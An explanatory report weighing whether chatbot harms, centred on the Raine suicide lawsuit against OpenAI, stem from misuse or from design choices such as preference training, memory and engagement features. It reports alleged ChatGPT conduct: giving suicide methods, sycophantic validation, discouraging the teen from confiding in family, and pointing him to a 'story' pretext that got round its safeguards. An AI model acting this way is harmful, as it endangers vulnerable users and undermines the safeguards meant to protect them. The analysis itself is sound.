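# Whether harms from chatbots are misuse or are built into how they are designed

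## The dispute and the terms it turns on

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in everyday written or spoken language. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for schoolwork, office work, medical questions or companionship. Some have died by suicide, developed delusions or attacked others after using one, and people disagree about why. Chatbot makers have said that the user misused the product. Bereaved families and some researchers say the harm results from how the company trained and built the chatbot. Others think the two causes act together. The disagreement has reached the courts. By December 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count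 eight more that state attorneys general announced that October.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, both sides accept that he had talked with ChatGPT about suicide, that it repeatedly displayed messages pointing him to help, and that he tried to get around its warnings.

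Most of the rest is allegation. In their *First Amended Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT went from homework aid to their son's closest confidant within months, gave him information about methods, urged him to hide his thoughts from his family, and offered to draft his suicide note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's main arguments, that the chatbot directed the son to help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) calls the family's chat excerpts selective but does not call them false.

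The number of warnings is also unsettled. A Washington Post analysis of Raine's account data found 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's figure is different, possibly because it includes referrals to "trusted individuals" as well as to crisis services.

### How a chatbot is made

Saying that a harm comes from "design" implies that somebody's decision led to it, so it helps to know what a company decides when it makes a chatbot, and at what stage.

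The work starts with pretraining. Engineers take a language model, which is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and run an enormous amount of text through it, much of it from the internet. They adjust the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. According to *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), a review of the risks to everyday users, the finished model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a marker that means "stop". At this stage nobody has chosen a personality for the model. It can continue a medical textbook, a love letter or a quarrel on a forum, but it is poor at conversation because continuing a text is different from answering a person.

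Preference training turns the text-continuer into something people want to talk to. Human raters compare answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use many of these judgements to train a second model, the preference model, to estimate how well people would rate any answer. The chatbot then produces answers, the preference model gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the chatbot's numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

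The procedure passes on the raters' tastes, including tastes that nobody at the company would defend. If raters pick a soothing answer over a blunt and accurate one slightly more often than they should, the preference model learns that bias. Over many rounds of training, the chatbot becomes more soothing and less accurate, though no engineer wrote a rule telling it to. Whether this outcome counts as a design choice is part of the dispute, because the company chose the raters, the questions it put to them and the tests the model had to pass before release, but did not choose the bias itself.

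After training, the company writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that its software places before each conversation. The prompt may set the chatbot's name, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. A few paragraphs can make the same model a terse programming aid or a flirtatious fictional character, and staff can rewrite them in an afternoon without retraining the model.

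The system prompt is easy to confuse with the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for how its models should behave. In their complaint, the Raines treat edits to the Model Spec as "reprogramming" of ChatGPT. An edit changes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but it reaches users only when training or a system prompt puts it into effect. The date of an edit is therefore at best a rough guide to when ChatGPT's behaviour changed.

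A chatbot's model is part of an ordinary software product that has features of its own. Memory stores details from earlier chats and supplies them to the model in later ones, so users don't have to repeat themselves. Voice lets people talk to the chatbot aloud. Follow-up questions at the end of an answer encourage users to keep chatting, and they can come from training, the system prompt or buttons in the app. A company can change many of these features without changing the model. For example, OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let parents decide whether ChatGPT can use a teenager's past chats, according to Tuquero's (2025) article on the Raine case for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

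### Four senses of "misuse"

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI attributed the harm to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. Lawyers have good reason to plead all of these at once, but anyone trying to work out what happened has to separate them, because they describe different things and evidence for one can count against another. Most of this debate relies on four senses of "misuse".

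*Malicious use* means that the user intends to harm other people. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a subpoena of OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University. Wang and Kantarcioglu mean this kind of use when they exclude "misuse by malicious actors" from their review, which covers only everyday users.

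*Breach of terms* means that the user broke the maker's rules. According to OpenAI, its terms of use prohibit use by anyone under 18 without a parent's consent, use for "suicide" or "self-harm", and any attempt to bypass the product's protective measures. A user can breach the terms without bad intentions and without causing harm. For example, a 15-year-old who gets help with fractions without their parents' knowledge is in breach.

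*Unforeseeable use* is use that the maker could not reasonably have expected. Clear examples are hard to find and tend to sound silly, such as a hiker who turns left or right depending on the first letter of each chatbot reply and walks off a cliff. Foreseeable misuse is far more common. The maker did not intend it but could reasonably have expected it, as a chair maker can expect people to stand on chairs.

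*Off-purpose use* is ordinary use by a vulnerable person for something the maker did not intend. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. If that is right, she used the chatbot as people ordinarily do, by asking a question and taking the answer seriously.

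The word "misuse" fits that last case least well, because it presupposes that the product has a purpose from which the user strayed, and a general chatbot will discuss nearly anything. Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, told reporters that it is ambiguous whether chatbots provide "treatment or advice or companionship", and that conversations which start out harmless can drift (Fortune, 2025). The psychotherapist Grace Berman told Tuquero that people are confiding on a mass scale in systems nobody designed to be clinicians. Her remark can mean that users ask for something the product was never meant to give, which supports the misuse view, or that companies released a product that gives it anyway, which supports the design view.

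### Four levels of "design"

The term "design" is just as loose. A design choice is any decision the maker makes about training, product features, safeguards or who gets access, and a critic who blames "the design" may mean any of these.

Decisions about training cover the text, the raters, the reward signal and the tests before release. They shape how the chatbot talks, including how warm it is, how readily it agrees and whether it writes as though it had feelings. Product features are the memory, voice and other functions described above. The term also covers features a company might have included but didn't, such as a limit on session length.

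Safeguards are features meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a refusal, a crisis referral or an age check. A system must at least detect a danger and then act on it, and it can do the first without the second. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages in Raine's chats as self-harm content. The family complains that the conversations continued anyway.

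ChatGPT kept talking at least partly by design. A member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that the company had trained it to continue the conversation when a user brings up suicide, while directing the person to helplines, because users find an abrupt ending jarring, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. There are serious arguments for and against this approach. Ending the conversation may leave a frightened person with nobody at all, but a program that stays available all night may take the place of someone who could have come in person. A safeguard can therefore work exactly as its makers intended and still be the wrong safeguard. It can also fail to work as intended. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its protections might not take effect in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and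 hopeless place’*.

Access and marketing decisions determine who may use the product, what checks they must pass, when it goes on sale and what the company tells people it is for. OpenAI's terms required parental consent for minors, and the Raines asked the court for mandatory age verification, which would add an actual check to the written condition. Tuquero found that OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Raine used, in May 2024 with a promise of "more natural human-computer interaction". In August 2025, four months after his death, the company compared using the newer GPT-5 to chatting with "a helpful friend". Advertising a chatbot as a friend makes it somewhat harder for a company to argue that friendship was an unintended use, though an advertisement from after Raine's death could not have influenced him.

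The levels are hard to separate in the complaint by the Raines, who blame five features of GPT-4o: lasting memory of personal details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push to continue the conversation, and round-the-clock availability. Memory is a product feature, while mannerisms and sycophancy come largely from training. The push to continue could come from either product design or training. Almost any website is available around the clock, so this is a distinctive design choice only if one thinks chatbots should be unavailable at night, at least to children. Evidence about one of these features reveals little about the others. For instance, an experiment showing that a warmer tone makes people lonelier would not establish the effect of memory.

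### Sycophancy and engagement

Two words from the complaint recur throughout the literature, often as if they were one idea.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Wang and Kantarcioglu give the examples of chatbots wrongly admitting to mistakes when a user challenges them and copying errors the user has made. Validation is not always sycophantic, since telling a grieving person that her sadness makes sense is true and probably kind. The Raines quote ChatGPT telling their son, after he remarked that life is meaningless, that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". The same sentence would be unremarkable in a philosophy seminar, so whether it was sycophantic depends on who was reading it and what he had already written.

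Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it by time, messages or return visits. The Raines allege that their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and Tuquero cites their figure of about four hours a day by March. These numbers show heavy use but don't establish what drove it. The family connects the rise to a change OpenAI made to its self-harm rules on February 12. The timing fits that explanation, but it would fit equally well if his condition was worsening for other reasons and he wrote more because he felt worse.

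Sycophancy is a quality of a chatbot's replies, while engagement is how much people use it, and each can occur without the other. A programmer may spend eight hours a day with a chatbot that corrects her bluntly, and another user may find flattery cloying and leave. The dispute is over whether companies use sycophancy to increase engagement. Wang and Kantarcioglu give two accounts of sycophancy within a few lines. They write that it probably originates in preference training, because human raters and preference models sometimes favour a flattering answer over a true one. That would make it a by-product that a careful company would try to remove. They also describe it as a tactic that companies use to retain users. OpenAI rejects this second account. On the day the Raines sued, the company said that its goal is to be helpful and not to hold people's attention.

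### One pretext, several verdicts

According to his parents, Raine could get past ChatGPT's warnings by giving an innocent reason for his questions, for example that he was "building a character", as a novelist might. The question is whether that was misuse or a flaw in the design.

His conduct looks like a breach of OpenAI's terms, which forbid users to bypass its protective measures. It was not malicious use, since nobody suggests that he meant to hurt anyone else. Someone who defines misuse as a breach of terms will call this misuse and may consider the question settled.

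OpenAI also pleaded unforeseeable use, which is hard to reconcile with its claim of misuse. A company that prohibits both using its product for self-harm and getting around its safeguards has evidently foreseen both. Tuquero adds that OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who express a wish to hurt themselves towards help. OpenAI could argue more narrowly that it expected such conversations in general but not one that ran for months and took this course. That may be true, but it is a much weaker defence than "unforeseeable" suggests. The use therefore seems closer to "foreseeable misuse", which brings the dispute back to what OpenAI did about it.

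The family says that OpenAI's Model Spec required the chatbot to "assume best intentions" and to refrain from asking users what they meant. If so, the rules allowed the same pretext, a false but harmless-sounding reason, to succeed. The rules had a purpose, since most people who say they are writing a novel are doing so, and a chatbot that interrogated them all would be useless for fiction. But the company could have had the chatbot weigh the excuse against everything else the user had written. The message might have come from any young writer if read alone, but after months of messages about his own suicidal thoughts, it could hardly pass as research for a story.

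A single exchange can therefore involve both a breach of terms and a faulty safeguard. Neither establishes what would have happened if the pretext had failed. OpenAI points to suicidal thoughts that began years before Raine opened the app, while his parents point to the app's replies. Either explanation of his death could be true, whether he broke a rule or the rule was badly drawn.

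## The case that the harm lies in how people use chatbots

OpenAI's lawyers made the best-known statement of the misuse view on November 25, 2025, when they filed their answer to the Raines' lawsuit in San Francisco. They argued that Adam Raine broke the terms of use, that he got around the safeguards, that ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times, that he was at risk for years beforehand, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death. These arguments vary considerably in strength, and the last is hard to reconcile with the first two.

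### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

The breach of the rules on parental consent and self-harm is the easiest point to establish. OpenAI also cited a clause in which users promise not to "rely on output as a sole source of truth or factual information", according to TechSpot. This argument has some merit, since few people would blame a car hire company if a customer signed a promise not to race the car and then crashed it on a racetrack.

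People who hire a car sign an agreement, but under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect after Raine's death, people accept the terms by using the service. So a teenager can accept them by typing in a geometry problem. Few people read such documents. Under these terms, users rely on the chatbot's answers at their "sole risk", and OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater, where the law allows. The bigger weakness in blaming a breach of the terms is that the breach doesn't explain the harm. Parental consent would have cured one of Raine's breaches, but ChatGPT would presumably have sent him the same replies.

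The claim that Raine got around the safeguards is stronger, because it bears on how the harm came about. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI argued that he deliberately worked around the safety filters and repeatedly disguised his intentions. Such conduct is still misuse in the sense of breaching the terms, but it resembles taping back the guard on a power saw, because the user removes a protection the maker supplied.

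His parents give a different account. A TribLive column, citing transcripts in their complaint, reports that ChatGPT itself told Raine he could have detailed instructions if he was writing a "story". If so, he didn't have to invent the pretext, and it is odd to accuse him of getting around the safeguards when ChatGPT had told him how. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

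Safeguards can also fail without trickery. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT pointing to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later giving an answer that its safeguards should have stopped. To find out whether trickery caused the failures in Raine's case, someone would have to check whether a deception came before each harmful reply. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. It added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that the court would decide what became public.

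The referrals are probably OpenAI's most sympathetic argument, and the argument doesn't depend on misuse in any of the four senses. A friend who had urged someone a hundred times to get help would feel that he had done what he could, but whether he had would depend on what else he said. DW reports that ChatGPT suggested professional help but also described methods, as long as Raine claimed the question wasn't about himself, and at times advised him against confiding in someone else.

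Other testers have found the same mixture. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as vulnerable teenagers and asked ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-injury. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these exchanges and found that the chatbot typically gave a warning followed by a detailed, personalised plan, according to PBS. When the group repeated its questions on a larger scale, it classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. The researchers were looking for failures and classified the responses themselves, so that rate is a poor guide to what an ordinary teenager would get. But the exchanges do show that a chatbot can give a warning and still provide harmful advice, so the number of warnings is weak evidence of safety. Robbie Torney, of the children's safety group Common Sense Media, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline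 while carrying on the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement and overdependence".

Both sides cite counts from Raine's chats, and both sets of counts deserve some suspicion. The parents say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, while OpenAI's monitoring flagged a little over 200 mentions by their son, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Free Press Journal reports the Washington Post's count of 74 warnings alongside 243 mentions of one method. But a referral to a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, and ChatGPT writes at greater length than most teenagers (one of its replies to Raine ran to 384 words), so it would probably use the word more often even if nothing were wrong with its replies. OpenAI's own referral count is less impressive when compared with the 377 messages its systems reportedly flagged, at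 roughly one referral for every four.

OpenAI's account of Raine's earlier life is the most serious part of its answer. Raine told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11 and that a larger dose of a medication had made his depression worse, according to TechSpot. He also said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored (Insurance Journal, 2025). Any of these could have contributed to his death, whatever ChatGPT wrote. This argument requires misuse, at most, in the sense of using ChatGPT for something outside its purpose.

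However, OpenAI's lawyers know these things because Raine typed them into ChatGPT, so the company's product had the information while he was alive. According to court records that Tuquero cites, Raine also wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it. ChatGPT advised against it and proposed that their chat be "the first place where someone actually sees you".

OpenAI also knew in general that vulnerable people used ChatGPT. The company wrote in August 2025 that it sometimes encountered users in "serious mental and emotional distress", and it had warned in a report before Raine's death that users might form social relationships with the chatbot and need other people less. A company with that knowledge can still argue that a user's illness caused most of the harm, but it would struggle to argue that the illness was unexpected.

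On causation, OpenAI told the court that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. Yet it also pleaded that his misuse caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". Lawyers may plead both, just as they may plead several senses of misuse at once, but it is hard to believe both. Misusing a chatbot consists of getting replies from it, so if the misuse contributed to his death, the replies presumably did too. If the replies made no difference, it doesn't matter whether he was allowed to ask for them. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment because such cases involve many circumstances that initial filings leave out. That is reasonable, and it applies to OpenAI's filing as well as the family's.

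### The other billion users

The general case for the misuse view doesn't depend on Raine. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, by OpenAI's count, and has since passed a billion. Most of them come to no harm of this kind, so it seems natural to look for the explanation in what sets apart the few who suffer terribly, such as an illness, a bereavement or an unusual way of using the chatbot. This is again misuse in the off-purpose sense, since most of these people broke no rule they knew of and meant no harm.

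That argument assumes that everyone is using the same product. Someone who asks for a soup recipe and someone who has confided in ChatGPT every night for seven months use the same app, but the second person's chatbot draws on stored memories and may be deep in a long conversation, where OpenAI says its safeguards become less reliable. Nor does the rarity of harm excuse a product, since brakes that fail on one trip in a million are still faulty. Even a small share of a billion users is also a large number of people. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, though that figure counts people in distress, not people harmed by ChatGPT.

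Defenders of the misuse view also say that nobody can make a general tool safe for every purpose. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that ChatGPT should not by default give instructions for suicide, but should help an adult write a story in which a character dies that way. The novelist and the person in danger may type the same sentence, as with Raine's pretext, so any single rule will sometimes fail one of them.

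This is right as a claim about perfection. But it excuses a particular harm only if the use that led to it was close to unforeseeable, and Altman foresaw the use in his example in detail. The argument also assumes that everyone must get the same rule. OpenAI says it once "specified a single ideal model behavior for all of our users", before it added protections for minors. In the same essay, Altman promised that ChatGPT would refuse to discuss suicide with users under 18, even for creative writing, and that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a minor with suicidal thoughts. He published this five months after Raine died. An age-based rule has drawbacks, since the system has to estimate users' ages and some adults may have to show identification, but it can protect the teenager without restricting the novelist.

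Restrictions would also hurt some users. Altman has said that OpenAI's tighter rules made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. The loss of help is a stronger objection than the loss of enjoyment, which may seem minor compared with a death. Tuquero notes that people find chatbots an affordable alternative to counselling. A lonely person who can't pay for a therapist loses that help if a chatbot refuses to respond in the middle of the night, and nobody will sue over that loss.

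Companies can measure whether safety measures make a chatbot worse for other users, and OpenAI has tried. In 2026 it gave its models short summaries of safety-relevant context to use in sensitive conversations. With its then default model, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm, while users in everyday chats showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. These were internal tests, and everyday chats would not show whether the summaries made answers worse for a novelist or a grieving widow. Still, the result counts against the idea that every gain in safety makes a chatbot worse for someone else.

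The argument from benefit creates a problem for the misuse view. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can provide "a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling". Tuquero cites a Harvard Business Review analysis from April 2025 which found that people use generative AI for therapy and companionship more than for anything else. If emotional support is one of the product's benefits, a person who seeks it is using the product as intended, and the company can't call the same behaviour misuse when it ends badly.

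### Adults who want a warm chatbot

Some adults know what a chatbot is and want one that flirts with them or behaves like a friend. Altman thinks they should have it. He says OpenAI staff describe the principle as "Treat our adult users like adults", and he would have ChatGPT avoid flirtatious talk by default but provide it to any adult who asks. In October 2025 he wrote that people who want ChatGPT to "act like a friend" should get that too. The principle has wide appeal outside computing. Adults drink, climb mountains and marry people their friends dislike, and most of us would resent a company that forbade these things for our own good.

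An adult who takes up the offer isn't misusing the product, because its maker allows that use. If things go wrong, the user is supposed to be responsible because they consented, so the argument depends largely on whether they did. Zane Shamblin, a college student in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025, aged 23. According to his family, he started using ChatGPT for homework, and casual talk about recipes and coursework turned into intense emotional exchanges after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Eventually he and the chatbot were writing "I love you". If the family is right, Shamblin never sought a companion, and the chatbot's warmth came with a new model. This objection doesn't apply to Altman's flirting example, because there the user has to ask first.

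Consent can also become outdated. A person may choose a devoted, agreeable chatbot while well and still be talking to it months later in a crisis, when its agreement could hurt him. Altman's principle allows for this, since he would extend freedom only as far as possible "without causing harm". But he also said in June 2025 that people would form "problematic or maybe very problematic" attachments to chatbots and that society would have to work out new guardrails. Given that prediction, it is hard to call such attachments unforeseeable, and OpenAI could at least start on the guardrails itself rather than leave them to society. In any case, the argument does not help the company with Raine, who was a minor.

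### Are tools neutral?

The misuse view draws on an older idea that only the uses of tools, and not the tools themselves, are good or bad. Its most explicit defence is the philosopher Joseph Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). Boaz Miller, a critic, reconstructs the argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* as follows. If artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, we could identify those values by examining the artefacts. We can't, so artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

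Pitt's example comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who claimed that the planner Robert Moses built low overpasses on Long Island to keep buses, and the Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport, from reaching the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's objection applies even if it is true. The height of the overpass is one of many numbers in the blueprint, and anyone who sees Moses's values in it needs a principled reason for not seeing them in the depth of the roadbed. Pitt also asks whose values an object would contain. A university president may see a football stadium as a mark of prestige, while a player may see it as a route to a professional career.

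Miller replies that values can affect people without anyone noticing them. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, but most passers-by see only a bench. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. This test is hard to meet, which is a reason for critics of chatbots to be cautious about using it. Memory and a friendly tone both have another reasonable justification, so neither would probably count as embodying a value.

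Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, rejects both Pitt's conclusion and Miller's argument against it. He argues that a proper description of an artefact must say what it is for, and that values can enter through intended functions and through harmful ones that nobody intended. This view suits the critics better because, if preference training has made a chatbot flatter people, the flattery can count against the chatbot even though no engineer asked for it.

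Other critics look at what a tool makes easier. Writing for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, John Danaher discusses the philosopher David Morrow's argument that technologies are not always neutral because they make certain options easier or harder. Chatbots plainly do this, since telling a friend about suicidal thoughts means waking him up and watching his face, while telling ChatGPT requires neither. It is harder to say how strongly a tool encourages an act, and this seems to vary from person to person. Miller carried a rifle for about three years of non-combat military service and felt as though he were carrying a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx and wrote that it was like becoming a superhero.

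Pitt's challenge to point to the values is also easier to meet for a chatbot than for a bridge. Miller notes that designers sometimes write their values down, and OpenAI does so at length in its Model Spec. In his essay, Altman openly ranks teenagers' safety above their privacy and freedom.

The neutral-tool idea works best for malicious use, where someone already has a purpose and picks up whatever will serve it. Raine came to ChatGPT for help with homework. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents say that he began using it "as millions of other teens use it" and that his reliance on it grew out of the conversations themselves. A hammer has no comparable influence on what its owner wants to build. Even if Pitt is right about artefacts, by his slogan people are responsible, including those at OpenAI who chose the training, wrote the rules and decided when to release the product.

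## The case that the harm lies in how chatbots are designed

In their original *Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine call their son's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Those choices include GPT-4o's five disputed features, such as lasting memory and constant availability. The Raines also blame the way OpenAI released the model, alleging that Sam Altman moved the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, which squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week.

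The reasoning behind the list is that OpenAI decided how ChatGPT would respond to Adam Raine, even though he chose what to type. If a product flatters people, remembers them and encourages them to keep talking, some unhappy people will confide in it, and its maker can't reasonably call that misuse. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Friend or Tool?* (2025), argues that companies' ability to shape a chatbot's voice undermines their claim to be mere conduits. OpenAI showed this ability in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 with a noticeably more muted tone and, after users protested, partly restored the older model within 24 hours.

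Other plaintiffs have adopted the theory. Allan Brooks uses almost the same sentence about "deliberate design choices" in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), so it has probably become a lawyers' formula. But Brooks says he had no mental illness before ChatGPT drew him into a crisis. If that is true, OpenAI can't point to a long history of illness, as it does with Raine. Bernard and Hendrix note that the claims by the eight states that sued in October 2026 resemble earlier ones against Meta. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, describes chatbots as "optimized to harvest user intimacy" in its *Litigation Case Study*, but it isn't a neutral observer because it advised the Raines' lawyers.

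The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Arshad that the case would be about whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". Accusing a company of overlooking things in its hurry is different from accusing it of deliberately making people dependent. The design view covers both accusations, and it can be divided into three versions that need different proof.

### Three versions of the accusation

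The strong version of this case is that chatbot makers knowingly put engagement ahead of users' welfare. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines support this claim with the history of OpenAI's rules. In 2022, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with replies such as "I can't answer that". Five days before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, under which ChatGPT was to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The parents say it made these changes to increase engagement.

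The rules don't establish that motive. Under the same passage of the Model Spec, ChatGPT was to encourage people to seek support and give them crisis resources, roughly as a helpline volunteer does. The parents also say that the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. But the text they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, so even under those guidelines ChatGPT might not have refused to respond to a teenager who said he felt hopeless.

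*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, offers better evidence of motive. It reports that by April 2025 OpenAI was judging ChatGPT partly by how many people came back each day or week. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. So managers apparently saw that safety and popularity could conflict. But the memo came six months after Raine's death, and wanting more users is not the same as accepting harm to get them. OpenAI says it seeks "healthy engagement" and counts return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. To prove the strong version,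 the family would need a document or a witness showing that somebody weighed the danger and went ahead.

The middle version is that training on approval produced harmful behaviour that nobody wanted. Proving it requires showing that training made the chatbot behave this way and that the behaviour hurt someone, but not that anyone had a bad motive. OpenAI has conceded part of this. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The Raines quote its admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". However, OpenAI released that update two weeks after their son died. Altman also called the previous update, from late March, too sycophantic. That update was in use during Raine's last weeks, but not during the winter when he began to confide in ChatGPT. The middle version also fits awkwardly with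 the word "deliberate", unless the deliberate choice was to release a model whose faults the company could have found.

The weak version of this case is that makers left out safeguards they could have added. It doesn't depend on their motives or on where the chatbot's manner came from. The Raines point out in their *Complaint* that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, and they argue that OpenAI could have made it refuse requests about suicide too. This is a good argument, but it proves less than they claim. They say that ChatGPT stops the conversation in copyright cases, but in another refusal they quote, it declines to make a picture of a public figure and then offers to help with something else. The comparison therefore supports firmly refusing questions about suicide methods more than it supports ending conversations.

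OpenAI also seems to have lacked a realistic test for a product designed for conversation. According to the Raines, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time. The score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI tested it over several turns for a comparison with GPT-5.

The evidence on detection is more mixed. The Raines cite OpenAI's claim that its moderation software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but they also say it gave a risk score of 0% to a photograph their son uploaded hours before he died. That failure is alarming, but it also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's systems detected everything and the company ignored it. Some of the inaction has a simpler explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and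 that the company did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. It does now, and parents can get alerts. The weak version has the best evidence of the three, although a safeguard that OpenAI could have added would not necessarily have saved Raine.

### From feature to harm

A feature can be unattractive without hurting anyone, so critics need to explain how each one could lead to harm.

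The Raines argue that ChatGPT's sycophancy, its constant approval, won their son's trust and led him to disclose more, and that ChatGPT then approved of what he disclosed. When he wrote that he found it calming to know suicide was possible, ChatGPT told him that many anxious people find solace in such thoughts. A therapist might say something similar but would presumably then ask whether he was safe. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) connects sycophancy with one-sidedness, because a chatbot that reinforces the user's view tends to leave out alternatives. Leaving them out may harm someone in despair more than the flattery does.

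A chatbot's human-like manner allegedly displaces the people in a user's life. Phrases such as "I'm here for you" encourage users to respond as they would to someone who cares, and a user who feels cared for by a chatbot has less reason to seek out other people. The Raines add that teenagers are worse at telling simulated care from real care. Their most striking example is a reply that has no obvious purpose in a homework helper. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see".

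Memory makes a user's bond with a chatbot seem personal. OpenAI turned it on by default and Raine left it on, so ChatGPT could draw on his interests, beliefs and fears when it answered him. His parents say this created the illusion of a confidant who understood him better than any human could. But memory also stored that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", which should have made the danger easier to spot. His parents make both complaints, which are compatible if OpenAI used the stored details to personalise replies but not to detect danger.

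Of the design features, follow-up prompts have the most specific link to harm. The Raines say that ChatGPT answered questions about suicide methods and then added invitations such as "I'm here if you want to talk more". Each invitation makes another message more likely, so conversations get longer and OpenAI's safeguards become less reliable. If that is right, a closing line that seems kind can make a dangerous answer more likely. But the same line might keep a suicidal person talking until they feel able to call someone.

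Constant availability matters mainly in combination with the other design features, because a chatbot that sounds human and never needs to sleep can replace human friends. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, the lack of a natural endpoint to these relationships. Human friends move away or lose touch, but a companion app stays available indefinitely, and some users of the companion app Replika have reported guilt at the thought of "abandoning" their companion. Designers could write in a gentle ending, as with some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s and after, which grew up, found a partner and left. The paper traces how causes like training for engagement may give a chatbot traits that lead to harm, and it presents most of these links as hypotheses for others to test.

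### What OpenAI learned from Replika

The Raines say it was "reasonably foreseeable" that vulnerable users would depend on ChatGPT and turn to it in a crisis. OpenAI had a chance to foresee this in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, when it was letting outside developers build products on its language model. One of those products was Replika, which lets people create an AI friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. Replika's use grew rapidly during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined it more closely.

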